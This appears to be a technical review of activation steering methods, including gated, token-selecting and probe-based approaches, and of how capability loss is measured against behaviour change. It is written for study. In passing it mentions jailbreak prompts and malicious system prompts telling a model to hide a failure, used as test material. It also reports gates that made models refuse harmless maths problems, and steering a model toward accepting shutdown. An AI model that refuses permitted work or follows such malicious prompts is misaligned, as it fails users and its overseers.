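# Limiting capability loss in activation steering with gates, token selection, fixed norms and sparse features

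## What activation steering is and how its cost is measured

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. To make a chatbot flatter its users less, or refuse dangerous requests more often, an operator finds a direction in the model's activations (its internal numbers) that goes with that behaviour, and pushes the activations along that direction as the model produces text. Because the weights don't change, the operator can turn the push up, down or off at any moment. But a push strong enough to change the behaviour also tends to make the model worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or factual recall. Several families of methods try to keep the change in behaviour and avoid this damage.

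### How a steering vector is made and applied

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that steering researchers often use. This vector is the token's activation, or hidden state. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer first adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of a feed-forward step, which works on the token alone:

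h_mid = h + Attention(LN(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(LN(h_mid))

LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each computation. The running sum is called the residual stream. Every later layer takes it as input, so anything a researcher adds at one layer carries through to the output.

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, collected 500 responses that displayed a trait such as joy, and 500 that displayed its opposite or nothing in particular. They recorded the activations at one layer and averaged each set:

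v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

What the two sets have in common mostly cancels, leaving the steering vector v. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used more closely matched pairs, each with the same question and two opposed answers, and took the activation at the position of the answer. Each behaviour had between 204 and 900 pairs. This paired method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA), and Nina Rimsky and colleagues published it in 2024.

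To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

h' = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative α weakens the behaviour. Plain steering adds one vector at one strength to every token of every input. The range of tokens varies a little in practice (Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer the whole prompt, while Raj starts where the model's answer begins), but both add the vector regardless of the input's content.

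The same α can also steer more or less strongly depending on the layer and model, because typical activation length varies across both. Raj therefore reports relative strength, which is the length of the added vector αv divided by the typical activation length at that layer. If activations there typically have length 50 and αv has length 10, the relative strength is 0.2.

### What happens as the strength rises

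Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of the target concept rises with α along an S-shaped curve, while cross-entropy (the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) increases in proportion to α² near α = 0. Experiments on eleven real language models mostly agreed with this. Cross-entropy rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at a high value. It levels off because of the normalisation step. When αv is much longer than h, LN(h + αv) is almost the same as LN(v), so the model's output no longer depends on what the user wrote.

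Up to a certain strength, steering can therefore change the behaviour effectively with little damage. Stronger steering changes it little further, while the damage keeps growing. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a geometric account of this damage. Training leaves activations concentrated in a certain region, and a larger push moves them further outside it, where the later layers handle them poorly.

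The theorem concerns average prediction over general text, and results on a single benchmark can differ. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering in some directions slightly raised a 2-billion-parameter model's exam scores. The gains vanished or became losses when they reversed the steering direction, which suggests that the steered concept happened to help with the exam.

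### Measuring the behaviour and the damage

Any test of steering needs to measure both target shift and capability loss. Target shift is how far steering moves the target behaviour from its unsteered level. Capability loss is the fall in accuracy or text quality on unrelated tasks.

Researchers score the target behaviour in a few ways. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, run a toxicity classifier over the generated text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, have a second language model rate from 1 to 4 how strongly a response displays a behaviour such as power-seeking. Raj mostly gives the model being steered two possible answers and uses the probability it assigns to the one that matches the behaviour.

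These scores are less reliable than they look. Yang and colleagues use a judge that an earlier benchmark had compared with five human raters. The judge's scores correlated with the humans' at 0.58, and the humans' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, so the judge is about as reliable as a human rater, and neither is very reliable. Multiple-choice scores also don't always predict how steering affects free writing. When Raj tested vectors that had worked on two-way choices on free writing, sycophancy still moved as intended in both directions, but hallucination, as scored by a judge, went up whether he steered towards it or away from it.

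On the capability side, the same few tests recur:

- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects.
- ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation.
- GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems, which the model has to work through in writing.
- IFEval and IFBench test instruction following with requirements that a program can check.
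- Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy on ordinary text, so a lower value means better prediction.

Capability loss depends heavily on how the researcher picks the steering strength. For each method, Luo and colleagues ran the benchmarks at the strength that maximised the target. Under plain steering, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 14.0% on GSM8K and from 66.3% to 25.0% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

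Raj instead first set a limit on capability loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, then chose the steering strength with the largest behavioural gain within that limit. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases. At the 1-point limit, 32 of them had no usable strength. At the 3-point limit, 55 had one, and in 40 of those the behavioural gain persisted on fresh data and the capability loss stayed within the limit.

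At settings that stayed within the 3-point budget on three benchmarks, GSM8K accuracy still dropped by 10.24 points on average and perplexity rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K figure is uncertain because every test used the same 64 questions, and the confidence interval included zero in 42 of the 56 cases. Even so, a method that does little harm to multiple-choice scores may impair multi-step reasoning.

### Four views of where the loss comes from

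Four families of methods each change one thing about plain steering to address a different suspected cause of capability loss. Gated methods address the steering of inputs that don't need it, and use a rule or a small classifier to decide when to steer. Token-selecting methods address the number of tokens steered, and steer only some of them. Rotation methods address the change in the activation's length, and turn the activation towards the steering direction while keeping its length fixed. The fourth family uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These methods address the steering direction itself, which may mix several concepts, and steer along selected features instead.

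These views can all be partly right, and there are others. Luo and colleagues, who steer inside the attention step, attribute much of the resulting capability loss to attention shifting away from the few tokens that matter for the task.

### Comparing methods at equal target shift

A degradation curve plots capability against steering strength or, better, against target shift. The second version matters because a modification usually weakens the steering as well as the damage, and anyone can reduce the damage by steering less. The fair question is how much of plain steering's loss a method gives back when both move the behaviour equally far:

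recovered share = (method − plain) / (unsteered − plain)

Each term is an accuracy, and the method and plain steering must be measured at the same target shift. A share of 100% means the method eliminates the whole accuracy loss, 0% means it does no better than plain steering with its strength reduced to match that shift, and a negative share means it does worse.

An invented example shows how much the matching matters.

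| Setting | Target score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | starting level | 75 |
| Plain steering, first strength | 45 | 72 |
| Plain steering, second strength | 70 | 60 |
| Variant, second strength | 50 | 70 |

At the second strength, plain steering loses 15 points of accuracy and the variant loses 5, which looks like a recovery of 10 points, or 67%. This comparison overstates the benefit because the variant also moves the behaviour less, to 50 instead of 70, and an operator who needed only 50 could have used weaker plain steering. A behaviour level of 50 is a fifth of the way from 45 to 70, so linear interpolation between the two plain settings gives an accuracy of 72 − 12/5 = 69.6. Plain steering therefore loses 5.4 points at that level, of which the variant recovers 0.4, or 7%.

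If anything, the straight line favors the variant. If losses start slowly and then accelerate, as the theory suggests, the true curve lies above the line joining two of its points. If plain steering had actually scored 70.5 at a target of 50, the recovered share would be negative.

Published comparisons often leave room for this error. In the results of Luo and colleagues, a gated method called CAST scores 41.8% on GSM8K and plain steering scores 14.0%, which looks like a recovered share of 45%. But CAST moved the four target behaviours only about a third to a half as far as plain steering did, so some of that 45% must come from weaker steering. We cannot tell how much from a single setting per method. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of steering along features, also tested only one strength and lists the full trade-off curve as future work.

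Other researchers match methods on geometry. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) puts several methods on a common scale of angles, because their strength settings have different units. Aparin and Gaintseva adjust each method until it reaches the same average concept score, which is the cosine between the activation and the steering direction. This isolates the effect of geometry well, but methods matched on angle may still differ in how much they change behaviour, which is what the operator cares about.

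Yang and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed here. They tested 23 methods and baselines on two models, varied the strength of every method with an adjustable strength, and plotted the average damage on eleven measures against how clearly the target concept appeared in the text. Steering could make the concept appear more clearly than a well-written prompt did, but every activation steering method that did so also caused more damage than the prompt.

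The recovered share is most informative when plain steering does serious harm. Because it divides by plain steering's loss, noise dominates the ratio when that loss is small. Aparin and Gaintseva measure MMLU on 300 questions, which at 70% accuracy gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, several times the 0.4 points at stake in the example. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

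### Inputs where steering should be off, and inputs where it is on

Plain steering treats every input alike, so one benchmark score describes the capability loss it causes. When a method can turn steering off for some inputs, the same score may reflect either how much steering harms the model when it is on or how often it stays off on the benchmark.

Suppose an operator steers a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Steering should stay off for a history exam question. If the gate never opens on exam questions, the model keeps its full unsteered accuracy on them and the recovered share is 100%, but steering still does as much damage as before whenever the gate opens. Suppose instead that the operator wants a cheerful tone in every reply, including replies to maths problems. Steering has to be on while the model does the maths, and a gate that opens for every input recovers none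 of the lost accuracy.

Luo and colleagues describe a loss of the latter kind. Under attention-level steering towards power-seeking, the model wrote in its answer to a GSM8K problem that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt. With their modified method, the model solved the problem and still produced the power-seeking content.

Accuracy on inputs that should be left alone also depends on how well the method tells them apart from inputs that need steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a method that steers only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Steering for compassion left a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's capabilities largely intact. When the target was honesty, neutral text also fell on the wrong side of the threshold, so the method steered exam answers that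 needed no correction, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points.

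## Steering only the inputs that need it

Researchers who build gates observe that most inputs need no steering, so a gate that stays shut on those inputs should not reduce the model's capabilities on them, however strongly the method steers when the gate opens. In their view, existing steering vectors already solve the problem of how to steer, and the remaining problem is to learn when to steer from the model's own activations.

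Selective steering works only if the inputs that need it produce different activations from the rest. This is true for many categories of input. For example, requests for help with a crime produce different activations from everyday instructions, and a simple linear rule can often tell them apart. Gated methods differ in how they separate the two groups and in whether steering switches straight to full strength or increases gradually.

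### CAST: one threshold, then full strength

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), and later researchers use it as the baseline for their own gates. CAST needs two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, which here makes the model refuse. The condition vector c points towards a class of prompts, such as harmful requests.

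To make the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer. This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, and they recorded the activations at the openings. For the condition vector, they had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, matched each with a harmless instruction, and averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt. For both vectors, they centred the activations and took the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled examples vary most, instead of subtracting one group's average from the other's.

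When a prompt arrives, CAST compares its activation h at a chosen layer with the part of h that lies along c. The cosine between the two is the same as the absolute cosine between h and c, so, leaving aside a small non-linear adjustment, the rule is:

g = 1 if |cos(h, c)| > θ, otherwise 0

h' = h + gαv

A grid search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold θ, and whether the gate opens when the similarity is above or below θ. On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate used layer 7 and opened when the similarity was below 0.048. Once a prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector on every later pass through the model, so a single check can turn on steering for the whole reply.

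Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Plain steering raised refusals on both kinds. CAST raised them almost only on the harmful ones, as in these three models.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
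| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has refusal training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

These are good results, but refusal rates are a poor measure of accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a small Qwen model under plain steering refused to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST the model answered, but it listed the European Union first, which isn't a country. The answer still counts as a success because the model didn't refuse. The harmless test prompts also came from the same collection of instructions as the harmless training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the gate handles other kinds of harmless input, such as maths problems.

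With the same method, an operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse prompts that contain hate speech or ask for legal advice. The operator can also reverse the comparison, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversing it worked better for categories that differ more in meaning from the others. A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions, presumably because legal questions overlap more with other topics.

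### K-CAST: a gate that picks the direction

A condition vector summarizes thousands of training prompts in one direction, which may lose detail. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, keep the individual activations instead. Their method, K-CAST, finds the k training examples whose activations are most similar to the new input's and takes a majority vote of their labels.

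K-CAST was applied to syllogisms, where the model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Language models, like people, tend to accept invalid arguments whose conclusions sound true. A negative steering strength generally made the models more accurate on valid arguments, and a positive one made them more accurate on invalid arguments. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed strength worked better than no steering. K-CAST therefore uses the vote to choose the sign of the steering strength, negative if the argument looks valid and positive if it looks invalid.

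K-CAST raised accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%, the largest gain reported. A version of CAST adapted to choose the sign in the same way reached 81.0%. On Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST did not change accuracy, which stayed at 85.3%, but it made the model's errors depend somewhat less on how believable the argument was.

The 15-point gain is on the target task and should not be read as recovered capability. K-CAST steers every input in one direction or the other. The vote also predicts whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer, so part of the gain may come from the steering vector passing the classifier's answer to the output. Valentino and colleagues measured side effects only for fixed-strength steering on other models, where perplexity on English text rose by 2% to 9% and Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2% on a separate deduction test.

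### MERA: push only as far as the boundary

With CAST, an input just past the threshold gets the same push as one far beyond it. Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), which Hedström and colleagues published in 2025, makes the push depend on how far past the threshold the input lies. It starts from a linear probe that estimates the probability p(h) that an activation leads to an error or some other unwanted behaviour, and from a limit p* on that probability. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, write the problem as finding the shortest vector u that brings the estimate down to the limit:

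minimise ‖u‖² subject to p(h + u) ≤ p*

If the probe computes w·h + b and squashes the result into a probability, the answer has a closed form. Where p(h) is already at or below p*, u is zero and MERA leaves the activation alone. Elsewhere:

u = −[(w·h + b − logit p*) / ‖w‖²] w

Here logit p* is the probe's raw output at the limit. The length of u is the distance from the activation to the boundary where the probe's estimate equals p*, so activations farther past the boundary get a larger push.

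This design limits MERA to the probe's own direction w, so it can't scale a steering vector from another source. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), a later paper on adapting steering strength to the input, credits MERA with clear accuracy gains over plain steering but notes that it was designed mainly for tasks with labelled answers, not open-ended writing.

### DSAS: a probe at every layer

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues designed dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), a gate meant to work with any steering method. DSAS learns from three small sets of text, each with 32 sentences in the toxicity experiments. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows the wanted behaviour, and the control set holds neutral text that steering should leave alone.

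The source and target sets determine the push. The source and control sets train the gate, a logistic probe at each steered layer that learns from the average activation of each sentence. Its output g runs from 0 for text that resembles the control set to 1 for text that resembles the source set. If T(h) is the activation after full steering, DSAS moves only part of the way there:

h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

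For plain steering, T(h) = h + αv, so the formula reduces to h' = h + gαv, where the gate g multiplies the steering strength α. DSAS computes g separately for each token, so the effective strength can also vary within a reply.

The control set matters when the target is narrow. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, using refusal sentences as the target. Most harmless text is neither about bananas nor a refusal, so a method that protects only text resembling the target has no examples of the other text it should leave unchanged. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, MERA has this limitation. In the same demonstration, the model was given a fairy tale about an old man in a forest to continue. Plain steering turned the continuation into a programming question, while DSAS at twice the strength produced one that was still about the old man and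 said he had many children.

A poor probe does limited harm. When the researchers added heavy noise to its training data, g settled around 0.5 for every input, and DSAS behaved like plain steering at half strength. Even with the probes running, DSAS generated text only about 2% to 6% more slowly than plain steering.

### AlphaSteer: a push that cancels on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without an explicit gate. They replace the fixed steering vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation itself:

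h' = h + αΔh

They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. To get the first property, they collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H and look for directions in which those activations barely vary from zero. These directions make up the null space of H. In practice few directions are completely empty, so they find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ and treat those with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space. If U holds these eigenvectors as columns, then

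P = UUᵀ

is a projection that keeps the null-space part of any activation and deletes the rest. Harmless activations have almost nothing in that part, so Ph ≈ 0. Writing Δ as a learned matrix times P then guarantees that the push nearly vanishes on prompts like those in H. Finally, regularised least squares fits the learned matrix so that malicious activations, after the projection, map to r.

The guarantee covers only prompts whose activations resemble those in the sample. The activations of a different kind of harmless prompt may have a sizeable component in the null space, and the construction does not keep the steering small for such a prompt.

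Sheng and colleagues tested refusal on seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training). They compared AlphaSteer with plain steering along the same refusal vector and with CAST. The last column gives the share of harmless questions from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, that the model answered.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks refused | GSM8K | Harmless questions answered |
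|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 48.0% | 81% | 92.4% |
| Plain steering | 100.0% | 65% | 4.0% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 0% | 90.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 84% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 20.6% | 96% | 97.2% |
| Plain steering | 100.0% | 1% | 71.6% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 0% | 93.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 24.7% | 79% | 82.0% |
| Plain steering | 99.4% | 0% | 6.0% |
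| CAST | 73.0% | 0% | 76.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79% | 79.2% |

On Qwen, AlphaSteer recovers 94 of the 95 points that plain steering loses on GSM8K (99%), while achieving 97% of the target shift. On Gemma, it recovers 100% of the loss and achieves 98% of the shift. Both recovery figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because plain steering had already reached the ceiling on jailbreak refusals, and a lower strength might have refused nearly as many with far less damage. Still, when Sheng and colleagues varied the strength, AlphaSteer's scores on ordinary tasks stayed level as refusals rose, while those of the competing methods fell.

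Sheng and colleagues attribute CAST's zeros on GSM8K in the table to its gate, which classified maths problems as malicious and so triggered refusals. The same gate did not flag most of the XSTest questions. A gate's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of ordinary input, and a low rate on everyday instructions does not guarantee a low rate on maths. The rate also depends on the set-up, since CAST kept 41.8% on GSM8K in the comparison by Luo and colleagues.

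### The gates side by side on toxicity

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested all four approaches on reducing toxic language. For each method, they chose the strength that minimized toxicity while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3% of its original value, or about 2 points. Each cell gives the toxicity of the model's replies to provocative prompts, then MMLU accuracy.

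| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% / 60.8% | 18.5% / 53.1% | 29.4% / 74.2% |
| Plain steering (CAA) | 13.7% / 60.0% | 4.5% / 51.8% | 14.2% / 73.1% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% / 59.8% | 3.5% / 51.8% | 9.8% / 73.0% |
| CAST | 11.5% / 59.1% | 14.1% / 53.1% | 11.1% / 74.3% |
| MERA | 13.2% / 59.3% | 4.6% / 52.2% | 15.3% / 72.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% / 60.0% | 6.9% / 52.9% | 16.3% / 72.7% |

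Adding DSAS to plain steering lowered toxicity on all three models and changed MMLU by less than 0.2 points. The other gates did not reliably beat plain steering. However, MERA left less toxicity on every model than the ungated method it builds on, which pushes activations along a probe's direction at a fixed strength. On the smaller Qwen, for instance, toxicity was 13.2% with MERA and 16.5% with the ungated method.

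CAST did best on the largest model, where it scored higher on MMLU than any DSAS variant and had lower toxicity than plain steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that an MMLU answer takes only one token, and that DSAS gave the better trade-off when they measured perplexity over longer text. An operator who mostly needs short answers could still reasonably prefer CAST on that model.

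AlphaSteer left more toxicity than plain steering on Qwen 2.5 7B, although its results on jailbreaks were nearly perfect. A shortage of training data is a likely reason. For activations of 4,096 numbers, AlphaSteer's matrix has about 16.8 million entries per layer, while a DSAS probe has 4,097. With only a few dozen training sentences, the matrix can easily fit noise. DSAS's designers chose this low-data setting, which suits their method, and AlphaSteer might do better with more examples.

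Because the table holds the cost roughly fixed and lets the behaviour vary, it can't yield a recovered share. Another of the paper's experiments comes closer. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with steering applied to the residual stream after each feed-forward step, plain steering cut toxicity to 6.6% and MMLU to 55.6%. DSAS reached a toxicity of 6.4% with MMLU at 59.7%. Against the unsteered 60.8%, the recovered share is

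(59.66 − 55.62) / (60.83 − 55.62) = 78%

On Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives 62%, with a somewhat larger reduction in toxicity, but this ratio is less certain because plain steering lost only 1.2 points there. DSAS ran at strength 2 in these experiments and plain steering at strength 1, so DSAS steered up to twice as strongly where g is close to 1. MMLU can't measure any capability lost to this stronger steering, because the gate should stay nearly shut on exam questions.

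Gating also helped on a different task, though by a wide margin on only one of three models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes steering the models to admit when they don't know the answer to a factual question. It compares a probe gate with ungated steering at a strength that did equal damage on a reference group of questions. Among wrong answers that the model was unsure of, admissions rose by 29 points with the gate and 25 without it on a Llama model, 25 and 12 on Qwen, and 17 and 15 on Gemma.

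### What gate errors cost

A gate can open when it should stay shut (a false alarm) or stay shut when it should open (a miss). Suppose plain steering costs 20 points of accuracy on every input. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate steers one ordinary input in twenty, so the average loss on ordinary inputs is

0.05 × 20 = 1 point

If the gate also misses 10% of the inputs that need steering, those inputs keep their old behaviour. Gating then recovers 95% of the lost accuracy but keeps about 90% of the target shift that plain steering achieved.

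The operator can restore the full average shift by steering harder. The inputs that the gate catches must then shift 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much to make up for those it misses. Suppose that the shift grows in proportion to the steering strength, and the loss in proportion to the square of the strength, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for cross-entropy at low strengths. The loss wherever the gate opens then rises from 20 points to 20 × (1/0.9)² = 24.7 points.

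| Setting | Average loss on ordinary inputs | Loss where the gate opens | Average target shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 20 points | 20 points | 100% |
| Gate, same strength | 1 point | 20 points | 90% |
| Gate, higher strength | 1.2 points | 24.7 points | 100% |

Ordinary inputs hardly notice the difference. The inputs that the gate catches, rightly or wrongly, now fare worse than under plain steering.

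Often the operator can't restore the shift at all. If the model already refuses every harmful prompt that the gate catches, raising the strength produces no more refusals, because the prompts that the gate misses aren't steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that CAST's gate seldom opened on Gemma 2 2B, so raising the strength barely reduced toxicity and left MMLU intact.

The rarer the behaviour, the larger the share of steered inputs that are false alarms. If 1 input in 100 needs steering, then out of 10,000 inputs the gate in the example correctly steers 90 and wrongly steers 495, so about 85% of the replies it changes are to ordinary inputs. The average loss on ordinary inputs is still only 1 point, but the 5% that are wrongly steered lose 20 points each while the rest lose nothing.

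Real gates can be less accurate than the one in the example. On 600 comments held out from training, the DSAS probe classified 76% to 80% correctly, depending on the model. An all-or-nothing gate that opened for 20% of ordinary inputs would cause a 4-point loss. A graded gate can cause a smaller loss because, under the squared-loss assumption, the loss falls faster than the push. If it applied a fifth of the push to every ordinary input, the loss would be 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 points. Doubling the strength, as DSAS users tend to do, would raise the loss to 3.2 points.

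A second check can catch some of the gate's mistakes. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, steered a very small model toward accepting being shut down in simulated scenarios. The gate opened on 75% of the shutdown scenarios and wrongly on 8 of 96 unrelated ones. After the gate opens, the method tries up to five strengths and keeps the weakest one that changes the answer as intended without shifting probability away from the valid options. If none qualifies, it leaves the output unchanged. None of the eight false alarms changed an answer, but the method also switched the model's answer in only two of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, and in each of those only when the options appeared in one particular order.

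## Steering only some of the tokens

Once a gate like CAST's opens, it adds the steering vector to every token that follows. Researchers who select tokens consider this wasteful because many tokens already fit the target behaviour, even in a reply that needs steering. Steering these tokens hardly changes the behaviour, but it still moves their activations away from the region that later layers handle well. Skipping them should therefore remove a larger share of the damage than of the steering effect.

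The argument works only if tokens respond differently to a push. Suppose they all responded equally, and that the damage added up over tokens and grew with the square of the strength, as in the calculations above. If steering every token at full strength lowered capability by 20 points, steering every other token would lower it by 10. Steering every token at half strength would apply the same total push but lower capability by only 5 points. Skipping tokens blindly would then be worse than reducing the strength, so token selection is worthwhile only if it finds the tokens on which a push achieves the most.

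### StTP and StMP: a boundary for each token

Herbster and colleagues select tokens with a linear probe in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. To train the probe for honesty, they ran a model through 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake and a user asked about it. Each scenario came with two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), one to report truthfully and the other to deflect. The probe learned to separate the average activations of honest and dishonest responses. Its weights, rescaled to length 1, give the steering direction v̂, and its boundary gives a threshold m along that direction.

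For each token, both of their methods compute how far the activation reaches along the steering direction:

ρ = h · v̂

If ρ is at or above m, they leave the token alone. Below m, steer-to-target-projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed target value s, and steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP) reflects it across the boundary:

StTP: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂

StMP: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The target s is the average projection of the honest responses plus α standard deviations. In StMP, α = 1 puts the token as far above the boundary as it was below, and a larger α moves it further. MERA moves a token only as far as the boundary.

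The two rules treat borderline tokens very differently. In this made-up example, the boundary is at 0, StTP's target is 2, StMP uses α = 1, and plain steering adds a vector of length 2.

| Position of the token | Plain steering's push | StTP's push | StMP's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (already on the right side) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 (just below the boundary) | 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| −1 (far below) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

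Herbster and colleagues chose much higher strengths for real models. For honesty, they set α to 36 in StTP and 4 in StMP, so StMP moved a token seven times as far above the boundary as it had been below it. StTP's target, 36 standard deviations above the mean, is less extreme than it looks because the standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do.

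Checking each token adds almost no time. Llama 3.3 70B took between 60.6 and 61.3 milliseconds per token with any of the three steering methods and 60.9 without steering.

### Benchmark results for StTP and StMP

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could undo a malicious system prompt. One such prompt told the model to conceal a failure, and another told it to dismiss people in distress. A judge model scored the replies for honesty or compassion from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers picked the layer and strength with the highest score among those that kept the text at least 90% as coherent as normal. They then ran MMLU at those settings. On Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the results were:

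| Method | Honesty score | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Plain steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

With a benign system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

StMP's result on compassion is the strongest in the table. The method achieved 87% of plain steering's shift and lost 0.1 points on MMLU, while plain steering lost about 7 points. Plain steering at a lower strength is unlikely to match that. If loss grows with the square of the shift, plain steering at 87% of its shift would still lose about 5 points.

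On honesty, StMP lost 3.3 points of MMLU accuracy, compared with 13 for plain steering, but it achieved only 75% of the target shift. The two methods were closer on MASK, a second honesty measure that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure to lie. At the same settings, plain steering raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 77.1%, and StMP raised it to 75.5%. By this measure, StMP achieved 93% of the target shift while recovering about 75% of the lost MMLU accuracy.

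StTP did well on compassion and badly on honesty. It shifted honesty slightly more than plain steering did but lost over 3 points more on MMLU, so its recovered share was about −25%.

The results were different on Qwen3.6 27B. On compassion, token selection improved both behaviour and accuracy compared with plain steering. StTP scored 77 and StMP 78, against 71 for plain steering, and both stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model on MMLU, while plain steering measurably lowered MMLU accuracy. On honesty, both methods again kept MMLU nearly intact, but StTP scored only 66 and StMP 54, against 80 for plain steering. StMP achieved less than half of plain steering's shift, so an operator who needed the full shift could not have used it at the strengths tested.

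Results on two open-ended tests mostly matched those on MMLU. MT-Bench uses a judge model to score 80 short conversations, and AlpacaEval uses one to choose between the steered and unsteered models' answers to the same instruction. On Llama, StMP scored close to the unsteered model on MT-Bench for both targets, and StTP did so for compassion only. Plain steering did worse than the unsteered model on both tests at the strengths chosen for it.

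Herbster and colleagues later added a third target, toxicity, which they had not used while developing the methods. As steering strength rose, plain steering's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37% to 1%, where 50% would mean no loss. StTP stayed between 44% and 51%, and StMP between 49% and 53%. At the chosen strengths on Llama, plain steering scored 85 for non-toxicity, StTP 83 and StMP 79, all up from about 20. The researchers measured toxicity at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so the two sets of results come from somewhat different interventions.

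Some damage appears only over a longer conversation. To test for this, the researchers had one copy of the model play a distressed user and another, steered towards compassion, play the assistant for ten turns. Under plain steering on Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%, and the text became less coherent. This repetition rose less under StTP and stayed flat under StMP. Replies also repeated material from earlier turns, which happens to some extent even without steering. Plain steering increased this the most and StMP the least.

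### When neutral text falls on the wrong side

StTP's large loss under honesty steering came from the threshold problem described in the opening section. On Llama, neutral text fell near or below the boundary. The probe was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so its training did not determine where an exam question would fall.

StMP uses the same boundary, so it steers those tokens too. But its push shrinks to zero as a token approaches the boundary, while StTP moves a borderline token to the same distant target as a clearly dishonest one. This probably explains why StTP lost 16 points from the misplaced boundary and StMP lost only 3.

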